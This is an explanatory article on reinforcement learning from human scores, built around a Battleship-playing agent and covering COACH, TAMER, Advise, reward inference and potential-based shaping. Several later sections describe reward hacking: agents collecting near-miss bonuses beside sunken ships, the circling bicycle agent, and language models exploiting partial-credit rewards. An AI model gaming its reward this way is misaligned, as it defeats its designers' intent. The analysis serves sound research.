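People who had watched a bad dog tended to reward the step, and the others tended to punish it. The difference between the bad-dog group and each of the other groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the alright-dog and good-dog groups was not. The paper does not state how many people took part.

This is good evidence that people's scores depend on what the agent did before, but weaker evidence that the scores are advantages. A dog that always takes the detour does no better or worse than usual when it takes it again, so the advantage of that step is 0. Yet people gave the alright dogs an average of −18.3. Plausibly, they also wanted the dog to find the shortest path, and so compared it with that target as well as with its past behaviour.

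The advantage matches some sensible teaching habits. It shrinks towards zero as a good move becomes routine, so the teacher can gradually stop praising that move. It also lets a teacher reward a mediocre move while the agent is bad and punish the same move once the agent is good. In the robot study, COACH learned all five behaviours that the trainer attempted, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three that did not require building on earlier lessons. But the only trainer was a co-author of the paper who used these habits deliberately, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary teachers.

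COACH can fail if the teacher scores immediate results. The robot version also applies each score to earlier moves, but does not discount later scores. Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two paths. The left path gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while the right path gives 10 and then nothing. The left path is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH favors it at any discount factor. Their corrected version, E-COACH, includes the discount. They prove that it converges whether the teacher scores immediate rewards, agreement with a target policy or advantages, as long as the teacher is consistent. Ford's formula does not discount rewards, so the original flaw would not matter there.

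### The same shot with different scores

We can compare the four methods by changing only the teacher's score for D3. For the first and third rows below, the policy keeps a separate preference for each square and turns these preferences into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its preference. We set the learning rate to 1, which is far too high for real training but makes the changes easy to see.

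| Method | Before | Score −0.2 | Score +0.2 | Score +0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score added to environment reward: probability of D3 | 25% | 68% | 77% | 87% |
| Advise, C = 0.8: probability of D3 | 25% | 8% | 57% | 57% |
| COACH: probability of D3 | 25% | 21% | 30% | 46% |
| TAMER: predicted score for D3 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

When the agent treats the score as a reward, D3 becomes more likely even after a score of −0.2, because the hit that follows is worth 1.9. This is the credit problem we saw with Ford's formula, and the agent needs a baseline or many more games to overcome it. Under COACH and Advise, the sign of the score immediately determines whether the move becomes more or less likely.

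Of the four methods, only Advise cannot use the size of a score, which matters for near misses. Suppose a teacher gives −0.1 for a near miss and −0.6 for a shot into open water. If the scores are used as rewards, the near miss is worth 0.5 more. TAMER learns to prefer squares that resemble the near miss. COACH discourages both shots but gives six times as much weight to the one into open water. Advise records both shots as wrong but not which was worse.

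A designer could give Advise a different C for each level of the scale, for example 0.9 for a score of +1.0 and 0.6 for +0.2, so that strong approval would count for more than weak approval. But the designer would need to know how reliable each level is, and a low score for a mediocre move differs from an uncertain score for a good one.

A method that can use the size of a score may not do so in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version of COACH that accepts only −1, 0 and 1, so the score gives only the direction of the update. MacGlashan's robot trainer could give scores of −1, +1 or +4. Neither setup tests a scale as fine as Ford's.

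### Combining scores with environment rewards

An agent like Ford's learns from both the environment reward and human scores, and adding them together is only one way to combine them. Griffith and colleagues report that Knox and Stone tried eight ways and got the most consistent results from two that don't change the environment reward. The first, action biasing, adds a bonus for human approval only when the agent chooses a move. The second, control sharing, sometimes makes the agent take the move the teacher has rated highest. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* describes a later method that trains a TAMER agent alongside an ordinary reinforcement learner and takes a weighted average of their policies.

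All of these methods require the designer to choose how much influence the teacher should have. In the arcade-game experiments, a label was worth 100 points when the researchers added it to the reward in Pac-Man, but only 1 point in Frogger, where larger values made the agent loop endlessly. With the same settings on a bigger Frogger board, the three rival methods did hardly better than an agent without a teacher, while Advise still helped. Its one setting, C, describes the teacher, so it does not depend on the size of the game.

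In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that learned a potential from arbitrary advice, and claimed that it would preserve the best policy. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the claim was wrong and that correcting the method removed much of its benefit. Their alternative uses the advice only for choosing moves and gradually reduces its influence to zero. Bad advice can then slow the agent down but, under the method's conditions, does not change what it finally learns.

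A teacher's scores also have less effect when the agent already gives one move a very high probability. If an agent as heavily trained as Ford's gives one of two moves a probability of 99.9%, a "wrong" label in Advise with C = 0.8 lowers that to 99.6%. COACH would barely change it either, because its updates shrink as a move becomes nearly certain. So if the scores did stop Ford's agent from firing beside sunken ships, that habit was probably already weak.

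### Recent classifications

The vocabulary in this field is inconsistent. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* sorts methods into reward shaping, value shaping and policy shaping, and puts COACH in the last group. MacGlashan and colleagues use "policy shaping" to mean a teacher's practice of rewarding a mediocre move and later punishing it.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review, instead distinguishes methods by what they do to the environment reward. TAMER replaces it with the predicted human score, while Advise and COACH leave it unchanged and alter the agent's choices or updates. On this view, none of the three is reward shaping in the strict sense, and the 1999 guarantee about potentials does not cover them. The review credits COACH with a proof of local convergence and lists no comparable guarantee for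 Advise. The review is a single-author preprint without a systematic literature search, but its distinction helps identify which proofs apply to which method.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions. In its framework, a score is a measurement that helps the agent estimate an unknown reward function, and the agent then trains on the estimate. Advise and COACH change the policy directly, without estimating a reward function.

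Their framework also records the circumstances of each measurement, including how tired the person is and what state the agent is in. With that information, a learner could reconcile the scores of +9.8 and −18.3 for the same step in the virtual dog study, because the record would show that one group had been watching a bad dog and the other an alright one.

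## Inferring the reward function behind the scores

If a score is a measurement of an unknown reward function, the learner needs a way to work back from the scores to the function. The simplest way is a regression. The designer lists features of a move that might matter to the teacher, and assumes that each score is a weighted sum of those features plus random error:

$$h=w^{\top}\phi(s,a)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

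Here h is the score and φ lists the features, such as whether the shot hit a ship or landed next to one. The learner infers the weights w, which describe how much the teacher values each feature. The error ε has a typical size of σ.

The linear version of TAMER fits the same kind of weighted sum, but it keeps one best guess for each weight and does not plan ahead. In the inverse approach, the learner plans using the sum as a reward function. If the regression is Bayesian, the learner also tracks its uncertainty about the weights. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any scores arrive, and each score updates this distribution to a more precise posterior.

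### What four scores reveal

Suppose a teacher scores four missed shots. Two near misses get +0.3 and 0.0, an average of +0.15. Two plain misses get −0.1 and −0.2, an average of −0.15. The teacher may value near misses more, or the difference may be due to chance.

We give each kind of miss its own weight, with a normal prior that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner therefore starts with no opinion about which is worth more. We also assume an error of σ = 0.3. After n scores with average h̄, the posterior for a weight is normal, with

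$$\text{mean}=\frac{n/\sigma^2}{1+n/\sigma^2}\,\bar h,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{1+n/\sigma^2}$$

With two scores of each kind, n/σ² is about 22. The weight for near misses has a mean of +0.144 and the weight for plain misses has a mean of −0.144, each with a standard deviation of about 0.21. The near-miss weight minus the plain-miss weight has a mean of 0.287 and a standard deviation of 0.293, so the learner should assign a probability of about 84% to the teacher preferring near misses.

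Eight scores of each kind with the same averages would raise the probability to 98%. Halving the error to 0.15 would have the same effect, because only the ratio n/σ² matters. Ford's participants gave about 95 scores each, so one teaching game could settle a question like this for one teacher if the model is right. If the learner wrongly assumed an error of 0.1, it would compute a probability of 99.9% from the original four scores.

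Since the agent can't recognise a near miss until it has found the ship, it would have to do this calculation late in the game or after it.

A regression treats the scale as a ruler, on which the step from −0.1 to 0.0 is as large as the step from 0.0 to +0.1. A teacher may not use it that way, since the first step crosses from criticism to neutrality. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, a method for learning rewards from several kinds of feedback, avoid this assumption by using only the order of the ratings. In their model, the person has an impression of quality, and thresholds divide the range of impressions into ratings. If R is the return of the behaviour and F is the logistic function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1), the probability of rating k is

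$$P(k)=F(\psi_k-R)-F(\psi_{k-1}-R)$$

The thresholds ψ do not have to be evenly spaced, but a fine scale has many of them. Ford's 21 possible scores would need 20 thresholds, which is a lot to estimate from one participant's 95 scores, especially if some scores hardly ever occur.

### Learning weights from chat messages

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) used this kind of regression on ordinary language in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* and called it an analogue of inverse reinforcement learning. In their game, a learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and +10 points. The learner could not see these values, but a teacher could, and sent the learner chat messages after each of ten levels.

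The researchers recorded 104 pairs of people playing the game, then built programs that turned each message into a number for how positive or negative it was and a list of the features it was about. "Good job" refers to everything the learner has just collected, "Top left would have been better" refers to the objects in that corner, and "I think Yellow is bad" refers to one colour. The regression uses the number in place of the score, and its weights are the values of the shapes and colours.

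Another 148 people then each taught one of three programs. Performance is the percentage of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten levels.

| Learner | Performance |
|---|---|
| Regression, messages taken literally | 34.7% |
| Regression with assumptions about how people speak | 42.8% |
| Neural network trained on the earlier conversations | 35.0% |
| Human learners in the first experiment | 44.3% |

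The second program assumed that a teacher probably likes a feature they mention without praising or criticising, and that features they leave out are not worth pursuing. Its advantage over the literal program was statistically significant. Both programs used the same regression, so the improvement came from a better model of the teacher. Unlike the programs, the human learners could see their total score after each level, which gave them some extra help.

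A score in Battleship is most like "good job", because it rates the whole move without naming a feature. In a separate test, Sumers and colleagues gave the programs one form of feedback at a time. The better regression reached 50.4% from praise and criticism of past behaviour, and 58.2% from statements about features. The +0.2 for a miss at D3 in our earlier endgame could be credit for touching the ship, for following up a hit or for narrowing the search. A regression can separate these features only if the teacher also scores shots that have one without the others.

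### Feedback as a choice

People give many kinds of feedback besides scores. They demonstrate a task, say which of two attempts was better, or switch the machine off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single way to interpret all of these. Whatever a person does, the learner treats it as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that the person tends to choose options with higher reward:

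$$P(c^*\mid r,C)=\frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\,r(\psi(c^*))\bigr)}{\sum_{c\in C}\exp\bigl(\beta\,r(\psi(c))\bigr)}$$

C is the set of options and c* is the one the person chose. The function ψ (not the thresholds in the rating model) translates each option into behaviour by the agent, and r is the reward of that behaviour. For example, a person can switch off a robot or leave it alone. Switching it off translates into the robot staying where it is, and leaving it alone translates into whatever it was about to do. If the person switches it off, the learner can conclude that they probably preferred the robot to stay where it is.

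The rationality parameter β determines how reliably the teacher picks the better option. Suppose a teacher compares a near miss with a plain miss, and the near miss is worth 0.3 more to them. If β is 0, they choose at random. If β is 1, they pick the near miss 57% of the time, and if β is 10, they pick it 95% of the time. As β grows without limit, their chance of choosing wrongly approaches zero. This model is called noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality after the physicist whose formula has the same form.

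To learn the reward function, the learner multiplies its prior by this probability for each piece of feedback. The method can therefore combine demonstrations, comparisons and other feedback, each with its own β. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models feedback with this formula and a reward function made of weighted features.

Jeon and colleagues cover reward and punishment, but only with the values +1 and −1. Studies have found that people judge an agent against what they expected of it, as in the virtual dog experiment. The model therefore treats the number as a comparison rather than a reward: +1 means that the agent's behaviour was better than the behaviour the teacher expected, and −1 means that it was worse. If a teacher expected a shot at D5 and punishes a shot at J10, the learner should conclude that D5 was better, not that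 J10 was bad in itself.

We can write the regression on graded scores in a similar form. The options are the 21 possible scores, and we replace the reward with minus the squared distance from the score the teacher intended. An error of σ = 0.3 corresponds to a β of about 5.6. This stretches the original idea, since the options are numbers rather than things the agent might do, but it shows that a small σ and a large β both describe a careful teacher.

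### How careful is the teacher?

Researchers have often set β to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether this matters, mostly with simulated people in small grid worlds. They found that demonstrations reveal the most about the reward when the person is highly rational (high β), but comparisons reveal more when the person makes many mistakes (low β).

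The reason is that a demonstrator has many options, and a careless one will often do something that reveals little about the reward. In a comparison, the learner picks just two options and can make sure that either answer would be useful. If a Battleship teacher is a poor player, asking which of two shots was better may be more useful than watching the teacher play. Ghosal and colleagues did not test numerical scores, so their results do not show where a scale like Ford's would rank.

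They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. With a higher β, the learner expects fewer mistakes, so it treats each one as stronger evidence. For example, the teacher who values a near miss 0.3 more than a plain miss might once pick the plain miss by accident. If the learner is deciding between the truth and the opposite possibility, that plain misses are worth 0.3 more, the accident favours the wrong answer by 1.35 to 1 when β = 1 and by 20 to 1 when β = 10.

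The researchers suggest estimating β with a calibration round, in which they tell the person what reward function to use and observe how closely the person's feedback follows it. In Battleship, a teacher could score a few dozen shots after being told to give a hit +1.0, a near miss −0.1 and any other miss −0.5. The spread of the scores around those values would give σ directly.

In a study with seven people, using an estimated β instead of setting it to 1 improved learning from demonstrations. The researchers had made demonstrating difficult by giving participants slippery controls. Using the estimate did not worsen learning from comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the simulations.

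A single number like β can't describe every kind of mistake. Estimating β worked better than using the default when the simulated people were short-sighted, but it made no difference when they were too optimistic about what would happen. When the simulated people were extremely short-sighted, all the reward functions the researchers checked fitted their behaviour about equally well, so the learner could not find the right one.

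### A miss that finds the ship

Short-sightedness causes a similar problem with scores, because a teacher may or may not count what happens after the shot. Suppose only a three-square ship is left, and it must lie within A5–F5. It has four possible positions: A5–C5, B5–D5, C5–E5 and D5–F5. The agent fires at C5 and misses. Three of the four positions include C5, so the ship must be at D5–F5, and the agent can sink it with its next three shots.

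The return from this shot is 2.9 because three hits follow the miss. A teacher who scores the immediate result might give it −0.5, while one who thinks about the rest of the game might give it +0.6.

A score of +0.6 for firing at C5 has at least two explanations. The teacher may want only hits and be giving credit for the information the shot provides. But C5 is also next to the ship, so the teacher may be scoring the immediate result and like near misses for their own sake. If the first explanation is right, the agent should sink the ship at once. If the second is right, every near miss is worth +0.6, so the agent should first fire at all the other squares around the ship.

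A low score is also ambiguous, because it might come from a teacher who scores only immediate results or from one who thinks ahead but didn't notice that the miss revealed the ship's position.

The formula for reward-rational choice does not settle whether the teacher is judging an action's immediate reward or its long-run value, Q. Jeon and colleagues mention a variant that replaces immediate reward with Q. The designer has to decide which version describes the teacher before the learner can interpret the score.

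Scores for other shots can help. The table shows what three kinds of teacher would give to three different misses.

| Missed shot | Scores the result only | Likes near misses | Counts the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5, as above | Low | High | High |
| Open water, but rules out many positions | Low | Low | High |
| Beside a ship whose position is already known | Low | High | Low |

The scores for the second and third shots distinguish the types of teacher that the first shot's score cannot. A designer could include all three types in the model and use the scores to infer which one fits, or could ask the teacher to score shots in one particular way. However, the designer has to think of the right types in advance, and real teachers may mix them. A teacher who scores shots by the information they give, but often misjudges how many positions a miss rules out, could produce scores that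 fit any of the three types.

### Aims and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem has no solution without assumptions about the person. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns what the person wants into what the person does. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the resulting policy:

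$$p(R)=\pi$$

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward function. One example is the planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it is given. So even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour does not rule out any reward function.

For example, suppose a teacher always gives +0.2 for a near miss and −0.6 for a shot into open water. All of these explanations fit:

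| What the teacher wants | How the teacher acts on it |
|---|---|
| The agent to win | Scores moves sensibly |
| The agent to lose | Scores moves in exactly the wrong way |
| Nothing at all | Types these numbers regardless |
| To type exactly these numbers | Always does so |

They predict the same scores in every future game, so collecting more scores would not help. This problem is worse than the degeneracy Ng and Russell found, which a learner can reduce by watching an ideal player under different rules.

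Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the first one in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, the second explanation is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses both parts. The last two need little more than a description of the policy. The first must also specify the teacher's actual biases, which are complicated. A full account of a person's biases would need to include details like those in one experiment they discuss, where irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

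The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex is less certain than the rest. The paper presents it as a conjecture and supports it mainly with examples. Unlike the basic theorem, all the claims about simplicity depend on the choice of programming language, because a language could have a very short command for the sensible explanation.

If the learner picks the wrong reward function, the agent can miss the best policy and lose return as a result. This loss is called regret. The paper uses an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that if any reward function is possible, then whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

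Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the task is hopeless. People constantly infer each other's aims and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. The paper calls these normative assumptions and suggests that a few might be enough for a learner to infer the rest.

In Battleship, a strong assumption of this kind is that the teacher wants the agent to sink the fleet. This rules out the last three explanations in the table. It leaves smaller uncertainties that can still affect learning, such as whether Ford's participant who gave so few negative scores valued misses or was just being encouraging.

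Calibration is another response, because it fixes the teacher's aim and measures their errors separately. It assumes that the teacher adopts the reward function in the instructions, and later makes the same sort of mistakes when following their own aims. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult to get people to adopt a reward function this way. But these assumptions are fairly modest, and the theorem shows only that a learner needs some assumptions, not that modest ones fail.

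### When the assumptions are wrong

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) summarises a theoretical analysis by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of how well three standard models of human behaviour tolerate mistaken assumptions. If a learner assumes that people always act optimally, any departure from that model can lead it to infer the wrong reward function. Noisy rationality was the most robust of the three and tolerated a fairly wide range of specific departures.

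Later work by the same researchers is less encouraging. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that a very mild error in the model of the person can cause a very large error in the inferred reward function. This does not contradict the earlier result, since a model can be robust to some kinds of error and fragile to others. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) specifies exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the learner draws faulty conclusions. These analyses mainly concern learning from behaviour, although according to the survey the earlier one has similar implications for learning from feedback.

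The survey also distinguishes teachers who type the score a move deserves from teachers who exaggerate because they think it will teach the agent faster. A teacher of the second kind might give −1.0 to every shot beside a sunken ship. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan found that a learner does worse if it wrongly assumes the teacher is adjusting the feedback to help it learn than if it wrongly takes the feedback literally. If the designer does not know which kind of teacher to expect, it is safer to take the scores literally.

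Using several kinds of feedback can also limit the damage. Baur and colleagues trained learners on simulated demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals, then made one kind of feedback less reliable than the learner assumed. When they added noise to the ratings, a learner that used only ratings kept 72% of its normal performance in one grid world and 51% in another. A learner that used all four kinds lost no performance in either. Unreliable demonstrations did more harm, reducing the combined learner to 38% and 50% of its normal performance.

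The comparison somewhat favors the combined learner, because it had more feedback in total. The noise was also random. The researchers note that real people may be biased or inconsistent in ways their simulations leave out, and several sources of feedback from the same biased person might all be wrong in the same direction.

In an experiment with real people, reported in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated recordings of an agent's behaviour. They often gave different ratings to behaviour that had earned similar returns from the environment. The paper interprets this as a sign of preferences missing from the environment reward. That may be right, but careless rating would produce the same pattern. Asking people to rate some recordings twice would help distinguish the two explanations, since real preferences would stay the same while random errors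 would change.

Most models also assume that the person behaves the same way throughout. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even the earlier work on human mistakes made this assumption, and studies people who are still learning. Ford's participants may have been learning too, because someone new to Battleship could come to understand during the teaching game why a particular miss was useful.

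Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand. This risk is serious in Battleship because Ford's handwritten rule already rewards the agent for sinking the fleet quickly. Inference is more useful in cases that such a rule doesn't cover, such as shots beside sunken ships.

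## The case for scoring a near miss above a plain miss

Another thing the software's rule leaves out is how close a miss came. The agent gets −0.1 whether its shot lands beside a ship or on the far side of the board. Ford suggests that a teacher could score the near miss slightly higher, but does not say why this should help. The reasoning is presumably something like this:

1. A beginner seldom succeeds, so most of its scores are for failures.
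2. If every failure gets the same score, the learner cannot tell which failures were better.
3. An agent that comes close is on its way to succeeding.
4. People can see how close a failure came.

Scoring near misses above plain misses should speed up learning if all four statements are true, as they are in some tasks. Battleship easily satisfies the last statement but only partly satisfies the others.

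### How rare success is

Some learners start with nothing but failures. *Agnostics* (2025) describes training language models to write code in many programming languages. For Fortran and OCaml, the rewards were zero for the first several training steps. If every attempt scores zero, the policy-gradient update is also zero, so the model learns nothing until an attempt succeeds by chance.

Credit for close attempts adds less when success is common. In *CADENCE* (2026), a method for training language models to reason, about 49% of attempts were already correct early in training. Giving partial credit to wrong answers that were numerically close raised the share of attempts that earned any reward to only about 55%.

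In Battleship, even random firing hits one time in five, and a complete training game contains 20 hits however badly the agent plays. Ford's agent had also finished millions of training runs before anyone scored it.

Extra rewards can also help when success is common but comes long after the moves that caused it. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) explain that reward shaping speeds up learning by shortening the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. But in Battleship the software reports a hit or miss immediately after each shot, so shaping can do little to shorten the horizon.

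### How much a finer score can add

A reward that only separates success from failure cannot rank two failures. *BOW* (2025), which trains language models to reason about the next word in a text, makes this point about a reward of 1 for the exact word and 0 for anything else. It instead sets the reward to the probability that a second model gives to the correct word after reading the first model's reasoning. Reasoning that narrows down the possibilities then gets a higher reward than reasoning that doesn't, even if neither identifies the word.

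We can calculate an upper limit on what a finer scale adds. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among N equally likely values carries log₂ N bits, which gives

$$\log_2 21\approx 4.4\ \text{bits},\qquad \log_2 2=1\ \text{bit}$$

for Ford's 21-value scale and for a two-valued score. A teacher reaches 4.4 bits only by using all 21 scores equally often, and the learner benefits only if the differences between them mean something.

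A teacher who scores near misses consistently provides far less information than that limit. Suppose the scores are +1.0 for a hit, −0.1 for a near miss and −0.5 for a plain miss. On a board with 60 near-miss squares, the most that Ford's fleet allows, a random first shot has a 20% chance of a hit, 60% of a near miss and 20% of a plain miss. The score then carries about 1.37 bits of information. The software already supplies 0.72 bits by reporting whether the shot hit, so the teacher adds 0.65. With fewer near-miss squares, the teacher could add at most 0.8 bits. Random errors in the scores would reduce the teacher's contribution.

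The teacher could add those 0.65 bits with two buttons instead of 21 values. The agent already knows whether it hit, so the teacher could press "good" for a near miss and "bad" for a plain miss. A longer scale would be useful for finer distinctions, such as how wasteful a miss was, or for a learner that sees only the human scores.

Even if every miss gets the same score, the agent can eventually learn that some misses were better shots than others. Shots beside a fresh hit succeed more often than shots into open water, and the agent can discover this by comparing how often each kind hits. The return also includes later rewards, so a miss that reveals a ship's position gets credit for the hits that follow. This learning takes many games, and near-miss scores could reduce that number, but only if closeness is a good guide to which shots are better.

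### When closeness is a good guide

If a robot's hand stops a centimetre short of a cup, a small change to the same movement will succeed next time. But in Battleship the program moves the ships before every game, so a near miss at C7 in one game is no reason to fire at C7, or beside it, in the next.

The agent can only carry over a habit to a new game, such as firing next to a hit until the ship sinks. That habit produces many near misses, and a teacher who rewards them encourages good play. But a shot fired at random into open water can also land beside a ship, and the agent has nothing to learn from that luck. A teacher who looks only at the distance to the ship gives both shots the same bonus.

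Language-model training has the same problem. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in this kind of training, recommends graded rewards because they give different scores to attempts on hard problems that would otherwise all score zero. It also lists ways models can exploit these rewards. In mathematics, a reward for numerical closeness can favour a wrong method that happens to produce a number near the answer, and a reward for overlapping words can favour text that doesn't answer the question. Graded rewards are safer when the task is to mark an object's position in a picture, because overlap with the correct area is essentially the goal.

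One solution is to base partial credit on a known cause of failure instead of on distance from the correct answer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a calculus problem whose answer is 117. An answer of 118 gets 0.6 because a model reaches it by doing the calculus correctly but overlooking an overlap at the origin. An answer of 116 is just as close but does not get 0.6. A good Battleship teacher would similarly score the reason for a shot, which requires more judgement than counting squares.

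### Scores based on hidden ships

People can detect a near miss if the ships are visible on their screen, and so can the game's own program, which stores every ship's position. The program could also add a bonus for near misses in each of the agent's millions of training runs. The argument for a human teacher is stronger in tasks where nobody can write down what "close" means.

A bigger problem is that the teacher can see the ships and the agent can't. Suppose the agent fires at E5 on an empty grid in two games and misses both times. The teacher gives −0.1 in the first game, where a ship is at E6, and −0.5 in the second, where no ship is nearby. The agent saw the same grid both times, so its policy cannot treat the two shots differently. If the two cases are equally common, it learns that a miss at E5 is worth −0.3.

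In general, an agent that learns from scores h can learn only their average over the arrangements of ships that fit what it sees:

$$\bar h(o,a)=\sum_b P(b\mid o)\,h(b,a)$$

Here o is the grid as the agent sees it, a is the shot, b is a possible arrangement of ships, and P(b | o) is the probability of that arrangement given the grid. The differences between arrangements behave like noise, even if the teacher's scoring is perfectly consistent.

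The average can still be useful when closeness correlates with something on the grid, as it does beside a fresh hit. An agent could get more out of the scores by using them as clues during the game, like a child told "warmer" or "colder". But Ford describes an agent that updates after each game, when the ships are about to move. The clues would also be unavailable in a real match.

### A small bonus can change the best shot

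A near-miss bonus can also teach the agent to prefer the shot that is less likely to hit. Suppose shot A has a 20% chance of hitting and a 10% chance of a near miss, while shot B has a 15% chance of hitting and a 70% chance of a near miss. A hit scores +1.0 and a plain miss −0.1.

| Score for a near miss | Average score for A | Average score for B | Preferred shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (no bonus) | 0.120 | 0.065 | A |
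| 0.0 | 0.130 | 0.135 | B |
| +0.2 | 0.150 | 0.275 | B |

If we only want this shot to hit, A is better. But raising the near-miss score by 0.1, the smallest step on Ford's scale, makes B look better. B's extra near misses don't help the agent, because the game reports them as ordinary misses.

The general condition shows why even a small bonus can do this. Let p be the probability of a hit, q the probability of a near miss, and b the bonus for a near miss over a plain one. Since a hit scores 1.1 more than a plain miss, B gets the higher average when

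$$b>\frac{1.1\,(p_A-p_B)}{q_B-q_A}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.1 × 0.05 / 0.60, or about 0.09. It is smaller when the two shots are almost equally likely to hit, so no fixed bonus is safe for every pair of shots. But choosing the worse of two nearly equal shots only slightly lowers the chance of a hit. The bonus does the most harm when it is large, or when the agent can easily get near misses from shots that have no chance of hitting.

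### Beside a sunken ship

The squares beside a sunken ship provide that opportunity. A shot there is always wasted, but it counts as a near miss if the teacher considers only distance.

Suppose only a one-square ship is left. It is equally likely to be on any of 30 unshot squares, and four of the other 29 are next to it. The agent can fire at one of the 30 squares or beside a ship it has already sunk.

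| Score for a near miss | Average score for searching | Score beside the sunken ship |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (no bonus) | −0.063 | −0.1 |
| 0.0 | −0.050 | 0.0 |
| +0.2 | −0.023 | +0.2 |

With either bonus, an agent that looks only at the next score tries every square beside a sunken ship before it searches for another ship. An agent that maximises the return has the same incentive if near misses score above zero. When it plays alone, it can still sink the last ship later, and at +0.2 each, the four squares around a sunken one-square ship are worth 0.8, almost as much as another hit.

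Language models exploit partial credit in a similar way. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that they often repeat early solution steps known to earn some reward. Its reward design subtracts 0.3 if a model repeats steps like this without reaching the correct answer.

This example supports using human scores rather than a simple distance formula, because a person who knows the rules would probably give such a shot a low score. A programmer could also fix the formula by counting only ships still afloat, but would have to anticipate the problem.

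### Rewarding progress instead of position

The best-known case of an agent collecting rewards for getting close is from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because part of every circle took it towards the goal.

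Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the mistake with a numerical example. Each step scores −1, and reaching the goal scores 100. A designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, so a step forward scores 2 and a step back still scores −1. Riding forward and back therefore scores 1 in total, and a bicycle that does this for long enough scores more than it would by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the round trip scores −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

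In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this correction into the theorem mentioned earlier. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is the potential, leaves the best policies unchanged.

To prove it, we add up the extra rewards over a game of T moves. The first two are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and, after discounting, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms with Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens to every potential between the first and the last:

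$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of the game, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Since the terms cancel within each game, the ranking is preserved even if the potential depends on ships the agent cannot see.

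Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless we know more about the task.

A near-miss bonus rewards a shot for being close, whatever came before, so it does not have this form. The agent can collect it at one square after another. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same distinction between rewarding the current value of a measure and rewarding an improvement in it. Rewarding the agent for getting closer is safer than rewarding it for being close, because the agent must move back and lose points before it can earn them again. This works only if the human teacher punishes every step back as strictly as they reward a step forward, which people who prefer to encourage the agent may not do.

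Distance is also a poor measure of progress in Battleship, because the next shot can go anywhere on the board. A better measure is how much the agent's shots have revealed about where the ships are. For example, we can set the potential to −0.1 times the expected number of further misses under optimal play.

The three-square ship from earlier lies somewhere in A5–F5 and has four equally likely positions. The agent should expect 0.75 misses before it sinks the ship, so the potential is −0.075. If it fires at C5 and misses, only D5–F5 is left. It then expects no more misses, and the potential rises to 0. Without discounting, the extra reward is +0.075, so the miss scores −0.025 in total. A shot beside a sunken ship rules nothing out, so it still scores the full −0.1. The theorem guarantees that the extra reward doesn't change the best way to play.

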